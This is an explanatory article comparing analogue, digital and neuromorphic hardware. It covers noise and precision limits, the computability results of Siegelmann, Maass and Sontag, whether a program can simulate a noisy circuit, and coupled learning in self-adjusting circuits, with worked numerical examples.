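# Analogue neuromorphic circuits and digital processors: differences in learning and response, and what they mean for machine minds and safety

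## What analogue, digital and neuromorphic hardware are

Almost every computer in use today is digital. It works on discrete symbols, in practice strings of ones and zeros, and follows a program that sets out each step. An analogue computer works on continuously variable physical quantities such as voltages and currents. Neuromorphic hardware is modelled on features of nervous systems, and engineers have built analogue, digital and mixed versions. The strongest AI systems run on digital chips. Some analogue circuits with a few dozen adjustable elements can learn simple tasks without a processor calculating the adjustments.

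People still disagree about how much the choice of hardware matters. Engineers argue about how much energy analogue circuits save and how much precision they lose. Another dispute is whether a circuit that learns by changing its own components does anything that a program calculating the same changes does not. A circuit that responds continuously and imperfectly may also act in ways that a stepwise program would not. Some writers on consciousness hold that a conscious machine would need analogue or hardware-bound computation. Functionalists reject this because they think that having a mind depends on a system's functional organisation, not its material. For safety, it matters whether people can copy, inspect and test what a machine has learned.

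### Two ways to represent a value

Analogue computation represents each value with a continuously variable physical quantity, so 0.37 volts can represent 0.37. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic analogue machine as a set of elements that each add, multiply or integrate over time. The user wires them together so that the circuit obeys the same equation as the problem. This makes the circuit an "analogue" of the problem, hence the name.

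Their example is exponential decay, in which a quantity x shrinks at a rate proportional to its size (dx/dt = −λx). The analogue version needs one integrator whose output feeds back into its input through a coefficient λ. When the output is set to 1 and released, the voltage falls along the curve. The digital version approximates the curve by repeatedly subtracting 0.01λx from x. With λ = 1, x goes from 1 to 0.99 to 0.9801, and after a hundred steps it reaches about 0.366, compared with an exact value of about 0.368. Smaller steps reduce the error. The program will give the same result on every run, whereas the analogue voltage will land near 0.368, with an error that depends on the components in that particular circuit.

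Digital machines get this repeatability from signal restoration. Suppose that 1 volt stands for a one and 0 volts for a zero. A logic gate that receives 0.9 volts treats it as a one and outputs close to 1 volt, so the 0.1-volt error goes no further. A bit can therefore pass through thousands of gates intact, even though each adds a small disturbance. It flips only if a disturbance is large enough to push the signal past a gate's threshold. An analogue stage has no fixed levels to restore the signal to, so the error carries into the next stage.

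Most digital chips also have a clock, a regular pulse that marks when every circuit moves to its next step. Abreu and Pedersen (2024) write in *Neuromorphic Programming* that physical neuron circuits run in continuous time, while a conventional computer only simulates time through its clock signal. Some digital chips have no global clock. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) classes Intel's research chip Loihi as digital and asynchronous, meaning that its parts do not wait for a shared pulse.

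Many chips combine analogue and digital signals and are called mixed-signal chips. Stanford's Neurogrid, from 2014, used analogue circuits to imitate neurons and the synapses between them, and digital circuits to carry spikes, the brief pulses neurons use to signal to one another. This division is common because discrete pulses degrade less than finely graded voltages as they cross a chip.

### One weighted sum in a circuit

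Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A weight is a number that sets how strongly an input counts. Training means adjusting the weights until the network's outputs are good enough, and inference means running the network on new inputs with those weights. Every query requires inference, whereas training is infrequent, so at scale inference can take more than 90 per cent of the energy and cost, according to Ulmann and colleagues.

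In many analogue networks the conductance of a component, which is how readily it passes current, plays the part of the weight. Ohm's law supplies the multiplication, since the current through a component equals its conductance times the voltage across it. Kirchhoff's current law supplies the addition: whatever current flows into a junction must flow out again. Take two components that share an output wire. The first has a conductance of 1 millisiemens (mS) with 0.2 volts across it, and the second has 3 mS with 0.1 volts across it. The wire then carries

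(1 mS × 0.2 V) + (3 mS × 0.1 V) = 0.2 mA + 0.3 mA = 0.5 mA.

The voltages are the inputs, the conductances are the weights, and the current in milliamperes is the answer. When thousands of these components are arranged in a grid, with rows carrying input voltages and columns collecting currents, all the columns produce their weighted sums at the same time. This is called in-memory computing because the array that stores the weights also does the arithmetic, so the weights don't have to move. A conventional digital chip moves them from separate memory to the processor, and *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) treats the energy this uses as the main problem that neuromorphic designs are meant to solve.

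Now suppose that the second component was made 5 per cent too conductive, at 3.15 mS. Its current is 0.315 mA, the total is 0.515 mA, and the answer is 3 per cent too high. The answer will be too high every time this circuit receives these inputs, and another circuit of the same design will have a different error. A digital multiplier also rounds its results, but every working copy of the chip returns the same result each time it receives the same numbers in the same format.

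The 5 per cent error is an example of device mismatch, a fixed difference between components made to the same design. Liu (2019), in *Harnessing Slow Dynamics in Neuromorphic Computation*, cites a measured spread of 9.4 per cent in the firing rates of neurons that all received the same constant current on ROLLS, an analogue neuromorphic processor, and describes this as low for such hardware. Noise is random variation from one moment to the next. Three quick readings of the half-milliampere output might give 0.498, 0.503 and 0.500 mA although nothing in the circuit has changed. Drift is a slow change in a set value. A component programmed to 3 mS might slip to 2.9 mS after some weeks, and the sum would then be 0.49 mA.

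Noise, mismatch and drift need different remedies. Averaging many readings reduces noise but not mismatch, and the time and energy this takes limit how precise an analogue circuit can usefully be. A single calibration can correct mismatch, but drift will undo the correction, so Ulmann and colleagues expect some analogue networks to need periodic recalibration or retraining.

### Three distinctions that people often merge

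Three questions about a chip are separate: whether it is analogue or digital, whether it imitates the brain, and whether it learns on the chip or receives its weights from elsewhere. People often confuse them, using "neuromorphic" as if it meant analogue and "analogue" as if it meant that the hardware learns by itself. *Neuromorphic engineering*, a lecture slide from the University of Washington, separates the first two by listing analogue chips among the things that neuromorphic engineering is not.

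Some analogue hardware, such as REDAC from the German company anabrid, is not modelled on the brain. A REDAC module typically holds 24 integrators and 12 multipliers, and a digital computer sets the connections and coefficients. Ulmann and colleagues used three integrators and two multipliers to reproduce the Lorenz system, a standard set of equations for chaotic motion. The equations fixed the circuit's coefficients in advance, so no learning was needed.

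IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, is the opposite case. Its million neurons and 256 million synapses are all digital, and the chip does not learn. IBM trained the networks on a separate system and then transferred them. Dharmendra Modha, who led the work, told *Communications of the ACM* that this procedure was a reason to go digital, because it needs a one-to-one match between software and chip, which leaking signals make harder to achieve with analogue circuits. So the three distinctions are separate, but a choice on one can push designers towards a choice on another.

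Loihi is digital and brain-inspired like TrueNorth, but it can learn on the chip. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes its built-in learning engines, which use local rules to update each connection's weight from signals available at that connection. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, also learns on the chip, but its neurons are physical, analogue circuits that run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biological neurons. *Neuromorphic hardware for somatosensory neuroprostheses* reports that, in benchmarks of this chip, learning corrected for the mismatch between its components. This correction is possible only when the hardware itself is used during training.

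| System | Signals | Brain-inspired? | Where the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Digital | No | On the chip, when it runs a training program |
| TrueNorth | Digital | Yes | Elsewhere |
| Loihi, Loihi 2 | Digital | Yes | On the chip or elsewhere |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital | Yes | On the chip or elsewhere |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Mixed | Yes | On the chip or elsewhere |
| HERMES (IBM) | Mixed | Loosely: memory and computing share components | Elsewhere |
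| REDAC | Analogue, with digital control | No | No learned weights; the user sets coefficients |

The H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, does train models, but the learning rule is software, and the chip would run any other rule as readily. The published classifications also disagree in places. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) and Katti and colleagues credit SpiNNaker, a digital machine from Manchester, with on-chip learning, while *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* lists it under off-chip training. Both descriptions can be true of different uses, because SpiNNaker's processors are programmable. Liu classifies the original BrainScaleS as analogue, while Katti and colleagues call its successor mixed. The neurons are analogue and the communication between them is digital, so the label depends on which of these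 the writer has in mind.

Contrastive local learning networks, or self-adjusting circuits, are analogue and learn in the hardware. Their elements change according to the difference between a free electrical state and one nudged towards the right answer. This rule is based more on circuit physics than on neurons.

### From differential analysers to the chips of 2026

Analogue computing is the older tradition. Mechanical machines predicted tides and the positions of planets, and in 1941 Claude Shannon gave a mathematical description of one of them, Vannevar Bush's differential analyser. Operators reprogrammed later electronic versions by moving patch cables. Digital machines took over when transistors became cheap. Hasler (2016), in *Opportunities in Physical Computing driven by Analog Realization*, also attributes the shift to a lack of theory in analogue computing. Digital designers had Turing's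 model of computation and layers of tools built on it, while analogue design looked like a craft that a few masters practised.

The revival began in the 1980s, and the Caltech engineer Carver Mead set out the case for it in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). Mead estimated that a digital chip of the time used about a ten-millionth of a joule per operation and that the brain used a billionth of that. He argued that much of the gap came from the way designers used transistors. Charging wires raised energy use by a factor of about 100. Using transistors only as switches raised it by another factor of 10,000, because an operation such as multiplication then took some 10,000 of them. He proposed letting the physics of the device define the basic operations instead. The current through a transistor can rise exponentially with voltage, a capacitor adds up charge over time, and currents flowing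 into a shared wire sum, giving "zero-cost addition using Kirchhoff's law". He used the term "neuromorphic" for systems that combined such operations with the organising principles of the nervous system.

Mead's main example was a silicon retina. Each point on the chip connected to six neighbours through resistive elements, so its voltage settled at a weighted average of the light nearby. The output was the difference between the local light and that average. Under even light the output should have been uniform, but mismatch between the transistors produced a random pattern. A later version corrected this by storing a charge at every point, and ultraviolet light let the charges shift until the outputs agreed. Mead regarded this as the simplest form of learning, and he expected the same mechanism to let larger systems build models of their surroundings.

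The retina demonstrated the first half of that claim on a small scale, but the second half was a forecast. Mead estimated, without a side-by-side test, that the retina used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per "equivalent" operation, a ten-thousandth of the energy used by digital chips made with the same technology. Katti and colleagues report that digital accelerators have since reached roughly 10⁻¹² joules per operation, so Mead's 1990 figure is little help in judging which kind of hardware is more efficient now.

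Analogue designers also lacked a good memory device. Hasler dates the first long-term storage element that could sit inside the computing circuit to 1995. Meanwhile, the largest neuromorphic machines became digital. Intel's Hala Point, built from Loihi processors, now has more than a billion neurons. *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?* (Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou, 2026) calls such machines emulations, because digital logic reproduces the neural dynamics, and reserves "realization" for hardware whose own physics carries out the computation. By that standard, most current platforms are not what Mead had in mind. The term "neuromorphic" is now used more broadly. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as a brain-inspired approach to hardware and algorithms, and does not require anything to be analogue.

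Analogue work continues at a much smaller scale. Ulmann and colleagues show a prototype of a fully reconfigurable analogue computer on a single chip, which is still being tested in the laboratory. Katti and colleagues judge digital neuromorphic chips to be closest to the market, and say that mismatch, drift and specialised manufacturing are holding back the other types. They expect neuromorphic chips to be widely used first in sensors and robots with limited power, running networks already trained on conventional hardware.

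## The case that analogue hardware changes cost and precision, not what can be computed

Engineers can correct for mismatch and drift in analogue circuits, or tolerate them. The standard view in computer science is that these circuits can perform a computation faster, with fewer resources or less precisely, but can't compute anything that a digital computer can't.

### Why a program can imitate a noisy circuit

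The argument starts from the limited information a real voltage can carry. An exact voltage would carry an unlimited amount, because its digits never end, but real voltages fluctuate. If a reading in volts fluctuates by a few millivolts, the digits beyond the third decimal place record only noise.

Every circuit also has a limited bandwidth, which is roughly the highest frequency at which its signals can still change noticeably. By the sampling theorem, 2 million readings per second are enough to reconstruct a signal with no frequencies above 1 megahertz. If noise limits each reading to 14 bits of precision, the signal carries at most about 28 million bits per second, roughly as much as a high-quality video stream. Real circuits don't cut off sharply at one frequency, but sampling somewhat faster captures everything that can be distinguished from the noise.

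Unlike a recording, a simulation must also work out how the circuit will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. The program does this by solving the circuit's equations, which describe how each component's current depends on the voltages around it and on its stored state. It solves them in small steps, which it can shrink until its error is smaller than the circuit's noise, and then adds random numbers with the same spread as that noise. Its outputs differ from the circuit's by about as much as the circuit's outputs differ from one run to the next, so no test of the outputs alone could tell the program from the circuit. This argument leaves open whether a simulated mind would be a mind.

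The argument also depends on a digital machine being able to solve the circuit's equations at all. Ulmann and colleagues review the relevant mathematics. In Shannon's 1941 model, an ideal analogue computer produces the solutions of polynomial differential equations, where each variable's rate of change is found by adding and multiplying the variables. The digital counterpart is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed program and an unlimited memory tape. Over any closed, bounded range of inputs, the two kinds of machine compute exactly the same functions of real numbers. This equivalence is also a reason not to treat analogue machines as weaker versions of digital ones.

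Which functions an analogue machine can compute depends on what "compute" means. Shannon's original definition required the output at time t to equal the function's value at t. The gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, can't be computed in this sense, but it can if the machine is allowed to take its input as a starting value and converge on the answer, with a longer run giving a better approximation. Digital computers work to this second definition, so it is the fairer one for comparing the two kinds of machine.

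### How many bits a noisy voltage holds

Thermal noise limits how many digits an analogue voltage can reliably represent. Charges in any component above absolute zero move at random, so the voltage on a capacitor, which stores charge, never settles completely. The fluctuation has an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A capacitor of capacitance C at voltage V stores ½CV². Setting the two equal gives a mean-square noise voltage of kT/C, and Delbruck, a neuromorphic engineer in Zurich, stresses that this value is exact. The circuit's resistance does not affect the result, because a larger resistor produces more noise per unit of bandwidth but narrows the bandwidth by the same factor.

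The typical fluctuation is the square root of kT/C. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For capacitors of 1 picofarad (pF) and 1 femtofarad (fF), a thousandth of a picofarad, this gives

√(4.14 × 10⁻²¹ J ÷ 10⁻¹² F) ≈ 64 microvolts

√(4.14 × 10⁻²¹ J ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ F) ≈ 2.0 millivolts.

Over a range of 1 volt, the larger capacitor has about 15,500 steps the size of its noise, and the smaller one has about 490. Each bit doubles the number of steps, so these correspond to 13.9 and 8.9 bits. These figures overstate the usable precision, because noise would often shift a reading to a neighbouring value. If the steps are six times as far apart, only about one reading in 370 is wrong, and the precision falls to 11.3 and 6.4 bits.

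With either spacing, adding one bit halves the step size, so the noise must be halved too. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of capacitance, so halving it takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy to charge the capacitor.

| Capacitance | Thermal noise at 300 K | Bits over 1 V (steps equal to the noise) | Energy stored at 1 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fF | 2.0 mV | 8.9 | 0.5 fJ |
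| 4 fF | 1.0 mV | 9.9 | 2 fJ |
| 16 fF | 0.51 mV | 10.9 | 8 fJ |
| 1 pF | 64 µV | 13.9 | 0.5 pJ |
| 18 pF | 15 µV | 16.0 | 9 pJ |
| 1.2 µF | 0.06 µV | 24.0 | 0.6 µJ |

The capacitor in the last row is more than a million times larger than the one that gave 14 bits, and it still stores only one number. A designer could average repeated readings instead of enlarging the capacitor, but this takes longer, because gaining one bit means halving the noise, which requires four independent readings.

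Thermal noise sets the minimum error, and mismatch between components adds to it. An uncorrected 5 per cent mismatch limits a component to a little over 4 bits, however large its capacitor. Larger components match each other better, but calibration can reduce matching errors without the extra size, according to an article in ACM Queue.

### Why analogue is cheaper only at low precision

A digital circuit gains precision by adding wires and gates, and each signal still only has to be readable as a one or a zero. Going from 8 to 16 bits roughly doubles the size of a simple adder and quadruples that of a simple multiplier. When thermal noise limits the precision of an analogue value, each extra bit takes four times the energy, so eight more bits take 65,536 times as much.

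In *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), Rahul Sarpeshkar compared the resources that analogue and digital computation use in electronics and in the brain. He concluded that a mixture of the two is most efficient, with information spread over many wires that each have an optimal signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the signal relative to the noise). He suggested that the brain probably works this way, and that this is one reason it needs only 12 watts.

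*Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) extends the analysis to living cells and sets out how the resources a computation needs grow with its precision. They grow as a polynomial in the number of bits for a digital design, but as a polynomial in the signal-to-noise ratio for an analogue one. Measured as a ratio of powers, the signal-to-noise ratio quadruples with each extra bit, so the analogue design's resources grow exponentially with the number of bits. This is because an analogue design puts all the information on one channel, which must then have very little noise. Above some level of precision, a digital design therefore needs fewer resources, whatever the technology.

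At low precision, the digital design is less efficient because it needs so many parts to begin with. Sarpeshkar compared two ways of adding numbers inside a yeast cell. The analogue adder needs two genes that make the same protein, whatever the precision, because the amounts add up. A 10-bit digital adder needs 163 logic gates. In his model, the analogue adder used less power up to nearly 10 bits and fewer protein molecules up to nearly 8. At 10 bits, either adder would use almost all of the cell's energy. These crossover points apply to addition in yeast and depend on the model's assumptions. When Sarpeshkar assumed that a digital "one" needed only a tenth as many molecules, the power crossover fell to about 7 bits.

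Estimates for chips are similar. Hasler estimates that analogue precision takes fewer resources than digital at 8 to 10 bits or less, and Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, says that analogue circuits can have an advantage, typically below 8 bits. This range is useful for AI because trained neural networks tolerate small errors. Murmann cites networks that run inference at 4 bits or fewer, whereas training tends to need at least 8-bit floating-point numbers. But low precision does not guarantee an analogue advantage. For networks with one-bit weights and signals, the mixed-signal chips he reviewed used about 4 femtojoules or less per multiply-and-add, and all-digital chips with a similar layout came close to that. Measuring the whole system, including memory and signal conversion, can also change the ranking.

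Hasler objects that comparisons like these consider only the precision at which a calculation starts. A digital machine rounds as it goes, so a long sum accumulates rounding errors, while currents meeting at a junction add almost perfectly. An analogue calculation that starts at 12 bits might therefore give a more accurate result than its starting precision suggests. Hasler also says that the numerical analysis needed to work this out was mostly never developed for analogue machines. Accounting for rounding could move the crossover for calculations dominated by long sums, but it does not change the rates of growth, since a digital designer can absorb the rounding by adding a few spare bits with few extra resources.

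Analogue designers can also avoid the steep resource demands of high precision by splitting a number into parts. Sarpeshkar describes an experimental chip that adds at 16-bit precision by linking four analogue units, each precise to 4 bits. The chip does analogue arithmetic within each unit but spreads the number over several channels, as digital processors do.

### The claim that analogue networks can exceed Turing machines

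The simulation argument relies on noise to make the information in a signal finite. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, partly in work with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, studied what neural networks could do without noise. The networks were recurrent, meaning they feed their outputs back in as inputs at the next step. Such a network can do what a Turing machine can do if its weights are ratios of whole numbers, and can also solve problems that no Turing machine can solve if its weights can be any real numbers.

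The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. Suppose someone numbers every possible computer program and builds a weight whose nth digit is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can work out all these digits. A network that holds the weight exactly can extract its digits one at a time by repeated multiplication and subtraction, and so read off the answer for any program. But the network is looking up an answer that whoever set the weight must already have known.

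Siegelmann's result is mathematically sound, but it assumes infinitely precise weights and a network that updates without error. On a 1-volt scale, the 1 pF capacitor cannot reliably store digits beyond about the 14th binary place. Reading the 100th would take a capacitor of about 7 × 10³⁹ farads.

Not all engineers have dismissed the idea that analogue computing could be more powerful than the Turing machine. Hasler wrote in 2016 that early models were beginning to show this. Ulmann and colleagues attribute the extra power to physically unrealistic assumptions. They report that it disappears once the computation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, leaving exactly the power of a Turing machine.

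### What noise does to that power

With a fixed amount of noise, the limit is much tighter. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by the computer scientists Maass and Orponen, models a machine whose state is a list of continuous values within a bounded range. At each step the machine reads a symbol and moves to a new state, and noise then shifts that state at random. After reading the whole string, it must answer yes or no, and the probability that it is right must exceed one half by a fixed margin. The proof also requires the noise to have a reasonably smooth probability distribution, as it did in every concrete case they examined.

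They proved that such a machine can do no more than a finite automaton, however small the noise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can check whether a string contains an even number of ones, but not whether a string of any length contains as many ones as zeros, because that requires counting without limit. Exact real-valued weights and unlimited running time do not remove this limit, because noise blurs neighbouring states together and a bounded range has room for only finitely many that remain distinct.

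How far noise moves a value doesn't reliably show how much harm it does. Maass and Orponen compare noise that moves a value x very close to −x with noise that scatters x over a wider band around its original value. The first moves many values much further, but it appears to do less harm because the original value is still easy to recover.

How much a noisy analogue network can compute depends on whether the noise has a maximum size. If the noise can never move a value by more than some small amount, a network can still do everything a finite automaton can, without error. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no maximum. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise at every unit cannot reliably tell whether strings of arbitrary length begin with a 0, whatever its size, weights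 and noise strength.

Maass and Sontag's proof follows two copies of the network that start in different states. At each step, unbounded noise gives both copies a small probability, at least c, of landing in the same spread of states, so the difference between their probability distributions shrinks by a factor of at least (1 − c). If c is 0.001 and the network must be right 90 per cent of the time, then after 224 steps the remaining difference is guaranteed to be too small to support different answers. For long strings, only the most recent symbols can affect the answer. The network can still recognise strings that end in 0, and Maass and Sontag show how to make it do this reliably by multiplying all the weights by a large factor. This pushes each unit close to one of its two extreme values, so the network resists noise by behaving almost digitally.

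These theorems don't rank analogue machines below real digital ones. A laptop is also a finite automaton because its memory is fixed, whereas an ideal Turing machine has an endless tape. Maass and Sontag allow almost any rule for moving between states, including one that restores signals to fixed levels. They also note that Michael Rabin proved a matching result in 1963 for discrete machines in which any state can jump to any other at each step. So a digital memory exposed to unbounded noise would eventually lose its first symbol too.

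The practical difference is how long that takes. If a bit is stored on a 1 fF capacitor with its threshold half a volt away, thermal noise of 2 millivolts would have to reach about 245 times its typical size to flip the bit. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance of that at any one reading is less than 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰⁰, so radiation or a worn-out component will corrupt the bit long before thermal noise does. The same noise slightly changes an analogue value on that capacitor at every reading.

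The limit found by Maass and Orponen is compatible with the full Turing power that Ulmann and colleagues describe, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Maass and Orponen fix the noise level and the range of states in advance, then let the input grow without limit. The Turing-machine result applies to ideal systems that can use more and more precision as a computation gets longer. Ulmann and colleagues report a recent proof that the memory a Turing machine uses corresponds to the precision an analogue machine must maintain. In a physical circuit, because of thermal noise, each bit added to the same voltage quadruples the energy required.

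### What a simulation leaves out

The best reply to the simulation argument is that imitating a particular circuit is much harder than the argument implies. The program needs a model of that individual circuit, including its mismatch, which the design drawings don't show. Mismatch already prevents engineers from training a network once and copying its weights to another analogue chip, as Ulmann and colleagues explain, and a simulator faces the same problem. Someone has to measure the components and remeasure them as they drift. That is manageable for 32 adjustable elements but could be impractical for millions. If the circuit also learns, a small error in the model can affect every update and grow during training.

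This difficulty is practical, because each deviation is a physical quantity and measuring it better gives a better model. Beyond some precision, the circuit's own noise hides any remaining error in a single response, although a circuit that learns over many steps may need a more precise model than one that does not learn.

Simulation may also be slow, because a program has to calculate what every component does at every step, whereas all the elements of an analogue computer work at once. According to Ulmann and colleagues, recent single-chip systems can take about a microsecond to complete an integration that takes a reference integrator one second. If a circuit has a million components, each needing ten operations per step, and the program needs 100 million steps for each second of the circuit's activity, keeping up would take 10¹⁵ operations per second.

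Most of this is engineering, but whether the gap could grow exponentially with problem size is a question of principle. Hasler recalls arguments around 1990 over John Hopfield's network for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people hoped that physical computing would solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning the time would grow only as a fixed power of the number of cities. No known digital method does this in every case.

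Ulmann and colleagues measure analogue computation by the length of the path that the solution traces out. They don't use running time in seconds, because a designer can speed up any differential equation by rescaling time, which leaves the path's length unchanged. By this measure, ideal analogue machines of Shannon's type and Turing machines can compute the same functions in polynomial time. So an analogue circuit of this kind may be a thousand or a million times faster at a given task, but it does not make a whole class of intractable problems tractable. The result does not cover quantum computers, which most researchers expect to make some intractable problems tractable.

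Constant-factor differences in speed or energy use still affect what people build. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, argue that the most successful AI methods have been those that suited the available chips, as neural networks built on large matrix multiplications suited graphics processors. Analogue hardware could therefore lead researchers to different algorithms. This effect would be important, but it is compatible with the view that a digital machine could run any of those algorithms using more time or energy.

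The last difference between a circuit and its simulation is noise. A program can match the size and statistics of the fluctuations but cannot predict the particular fluctuations a circuit will produce on a given run, and no improvement to the model would change that. This limit matters most for chaotic circuits, in which small differences grow exponentially. In the Lorenz system, with its usual settings, a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of model time. A disturbance of 64 microvolts on a 1-volt scale therefore reaches the size of the whole signal after about 11 units, and from then on the simulated and real paths are unrelated.

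But the circuit cannot repeat its own path either. If it is reset to the same starting voltages and run again, new noise makes its path diverge from the first in about the same time. A second circuit built to the same design would diverge sooner, because mismatch adds to the initial difference. If a program computed something different from the circuit merely because it couldn't reproduce one exact run, the circuit would also compute something different each time it ran. It is more reasonable to test whether the program produces the same range of paths with the same probabilities, which an accurate enough model can do.

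## The case that a self-adjusting circuit learns in a different way

The physicists who build self-adjusting circuits claim that these circuits differ from ordinary neural networks in how the adjustments come about. In an ordinary neural network, a program calculates the change to every weight, whereas in a self-adjusting circuit, currents settle under the laws of physics and each element then changes according to the voltages at its own two ends. A program that can imitate any noisy circuit can also imitate one that learns, and the physicists tested their learning rule in simulation before they built any hardware.

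### Why backpropagation needs a model of the whole network

Digital networks mostly learn by backpropagation. The program runs an example through the network, stores the intermediate results and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The error's sensitivity to one weight depends on the values of many others, so the program needs a description of the whole network.

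That description is exact for a network that exists only in software, but for an analogue circuit it is a model of a physical object, and mismatch and drift make it hard to keep accurate. *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) notes that gradient descent requires a near-perfect model of any physical computation, because small modelling errors can quickly compound over successive nonlinear stages. The paper presents an alternative that does not need such a model.

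### Deriving the rule from electrical power

Stern, Hexner and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in Physical Networks*, proposed the rule that these circuits follow and called it coupled learning. It relies on a property of resistor networks: when someone fixes the voltages at a few points, the voltages everywhere else settle at the values that waste the least power as heat. An element with conductance k and a voltage drop ΔV across it dissipates k(ΔV)², so the total is

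P = Σ k(ΔV)².

Suppose two elements with conductances k₁ and k₂ are connected in series between 0.4 volts and 0 volts, with an output at voltage V between them. The total power is k₁(0.4 − V)² + k₂V², which is smallest when k₁(0.4 − V) = k₂V. This equation is Kirchhoff's current law at the output, so the circuit minimises its power just by satisfying that law.

Coupled learning compares two settled states of the same network. In the free state, the trainer applies only the inputs, and the output goes wherever the physics takes it. In the clamped state, the trainer applies the same inputs and also holds the output at, or part of the way towards, the right answer. An extra constraint can't lower a minimum, so the clamped power P_C is never below the free power P_F. The two are equal only when the output would have gone to the clamped value anyway. The difference P_C − P_F therefore measures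 how far the network is from producing the answer without help, and the rule changes each conductance in the direction that shrinks it:

Δk = −α ∂(P_C − P_F)/∂k,

where α is the learning rate.

Changing one conductance affects the power directly, because k multiplies (ΔV)² in that element's term. It also shifts voltages throughout the network, which ought to make the derivative complicated. But the settled voltages already minimise the power, and at the bottom of a valley a small sideways step makes no difference to the height. If the clamped voltage stays fixed during the update, the indirect effects vanish and only the direct one remains:

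Δk = α[(ΔV_F)² − (ΔV_C)²].

The right-hand side contains only the voltage drops across the element that is changing. Stern and colleagues define power with a factor of ½, which only rescales the learning rate in the rule.

Each element can adjust using only the voltage drops across it, because holding the output at a new voltage changes the currents throughout the network. The drop across even a distant element therefore reflects the error at the output. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) relates the free state to the forward pass of backpropagation and the nudged state to the backward pass. The physical settling of the circuit replaces the chain-rule calculations done in software.

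Subtracting the free state also matters, because it makes the changes stop when the network gives the right answer. An older physical method, directed aging, skips this step and lets a material adapt while someone holds it in the desired state. Stern and colleagues report that it fails in highly constrained networks, including flow networks, because it lowers the energy of the desired state without minimising the error.

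### A worked example with two elements

Suppose that both conductances start at 1 and that the target for the output is 0.3 volts. In the free state the output is 0.2 volts, so each element has a drop of 0.2 volts. The trainer then imposes the full 0.3 volts in the clamped state, which leaves 0.1 volts across the upper element and 0.3 volts across the lower one. The squared differences are

upper: 0.2² − 0.1² = +0.03

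lower: 0.2² − 0.3² = −0.05.

With a learning rate of 5, the upper conductance rises to 1.15 and the lower one falls to 0.75. The free output becomes 0.4 × 1.15 ÷ 1.90, or about 0.242 volts, which removes a little over 40 per cent of the error. The power difference falls from 0.020 to about 0.006 in the same units. Repeating the procedure gives:

| Updates | Upper conductance | Lower conductance | Free output |
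|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.200 V |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.242 V |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.269 V |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.51 | 0.285 V |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.46 | 0.293 V |

The steps shrink as the free and clamped voltages converge, and the conductances approach a ratio of three to one. Any pair in that ratio solves the task, so a circuit that started with different conductances would end with a different pair but the same output. If the rule used only the clamped state, both conductances would keep falling even after the output was right, because the clamped voltage drops would still be 0.1 and 0.3 volts.

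Backpropagation would begin from the formula for the output, 0.4k₁/(k₁ + k₂). At the starting values, a small increase in k₁ raises the output by a tenth of that increase, and the same increase in k₂ lowers it equally. The program needs the value of k₂ to calculate the effect of changing k₁. If the lower element is 5 per cent too conductive, the program predicts 0.200 volts when the true output is 0.195. Engineers can feed the measured output back into training, but the program still uses the model to calculate the effect of each change. In coupled learning, the faulty element affects the real voltages, and both elements respond to those voltages.

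### How closely the rule follows a gradient

Coupled learning reduces the power difference, while backpropagation reduces the output error. In the example, gradient descent on the error would change the two conductances by equal and opposite amounts, but coupled learning changed them by +0.03 and −0.05. Drawn as arrows, the two pairs of changes point about 14 degrees apart.

Most of this discrepancy goes away when the trainer nudges the output instead of imposing the answer. With a nudge of size η, the trainer sets the clamped output at

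(free output) + η × (target − free output),

so that η = 1 imposes the target in full. For η = 0.1 in the example, the clamped output is 0.21 volts, and after division by η the squared differences are +0.039 and −0.041. The angle between the two arrows is now 1.4 degrees, and it goes to zero as the nudge shrinks.

The computer scientists Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proved a general result of this kind in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). Their method applies to any system that settles to a minimum of an energy function. It adds a small term, or nudge, that pulls the output towards the target, then lets the system settle again. As the nudge shrinks to zero, the shift between the two settled states gives the gradient of the error. With a nudge of size β, the estimate is off by an amount proportional to β. Nudging once towards the target and once away from it makes the discrepancy proportional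 to β² instead, according to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*. In the two-element example, this correction happens to remove the discrepancy entirely, even with a full-sized nudge.

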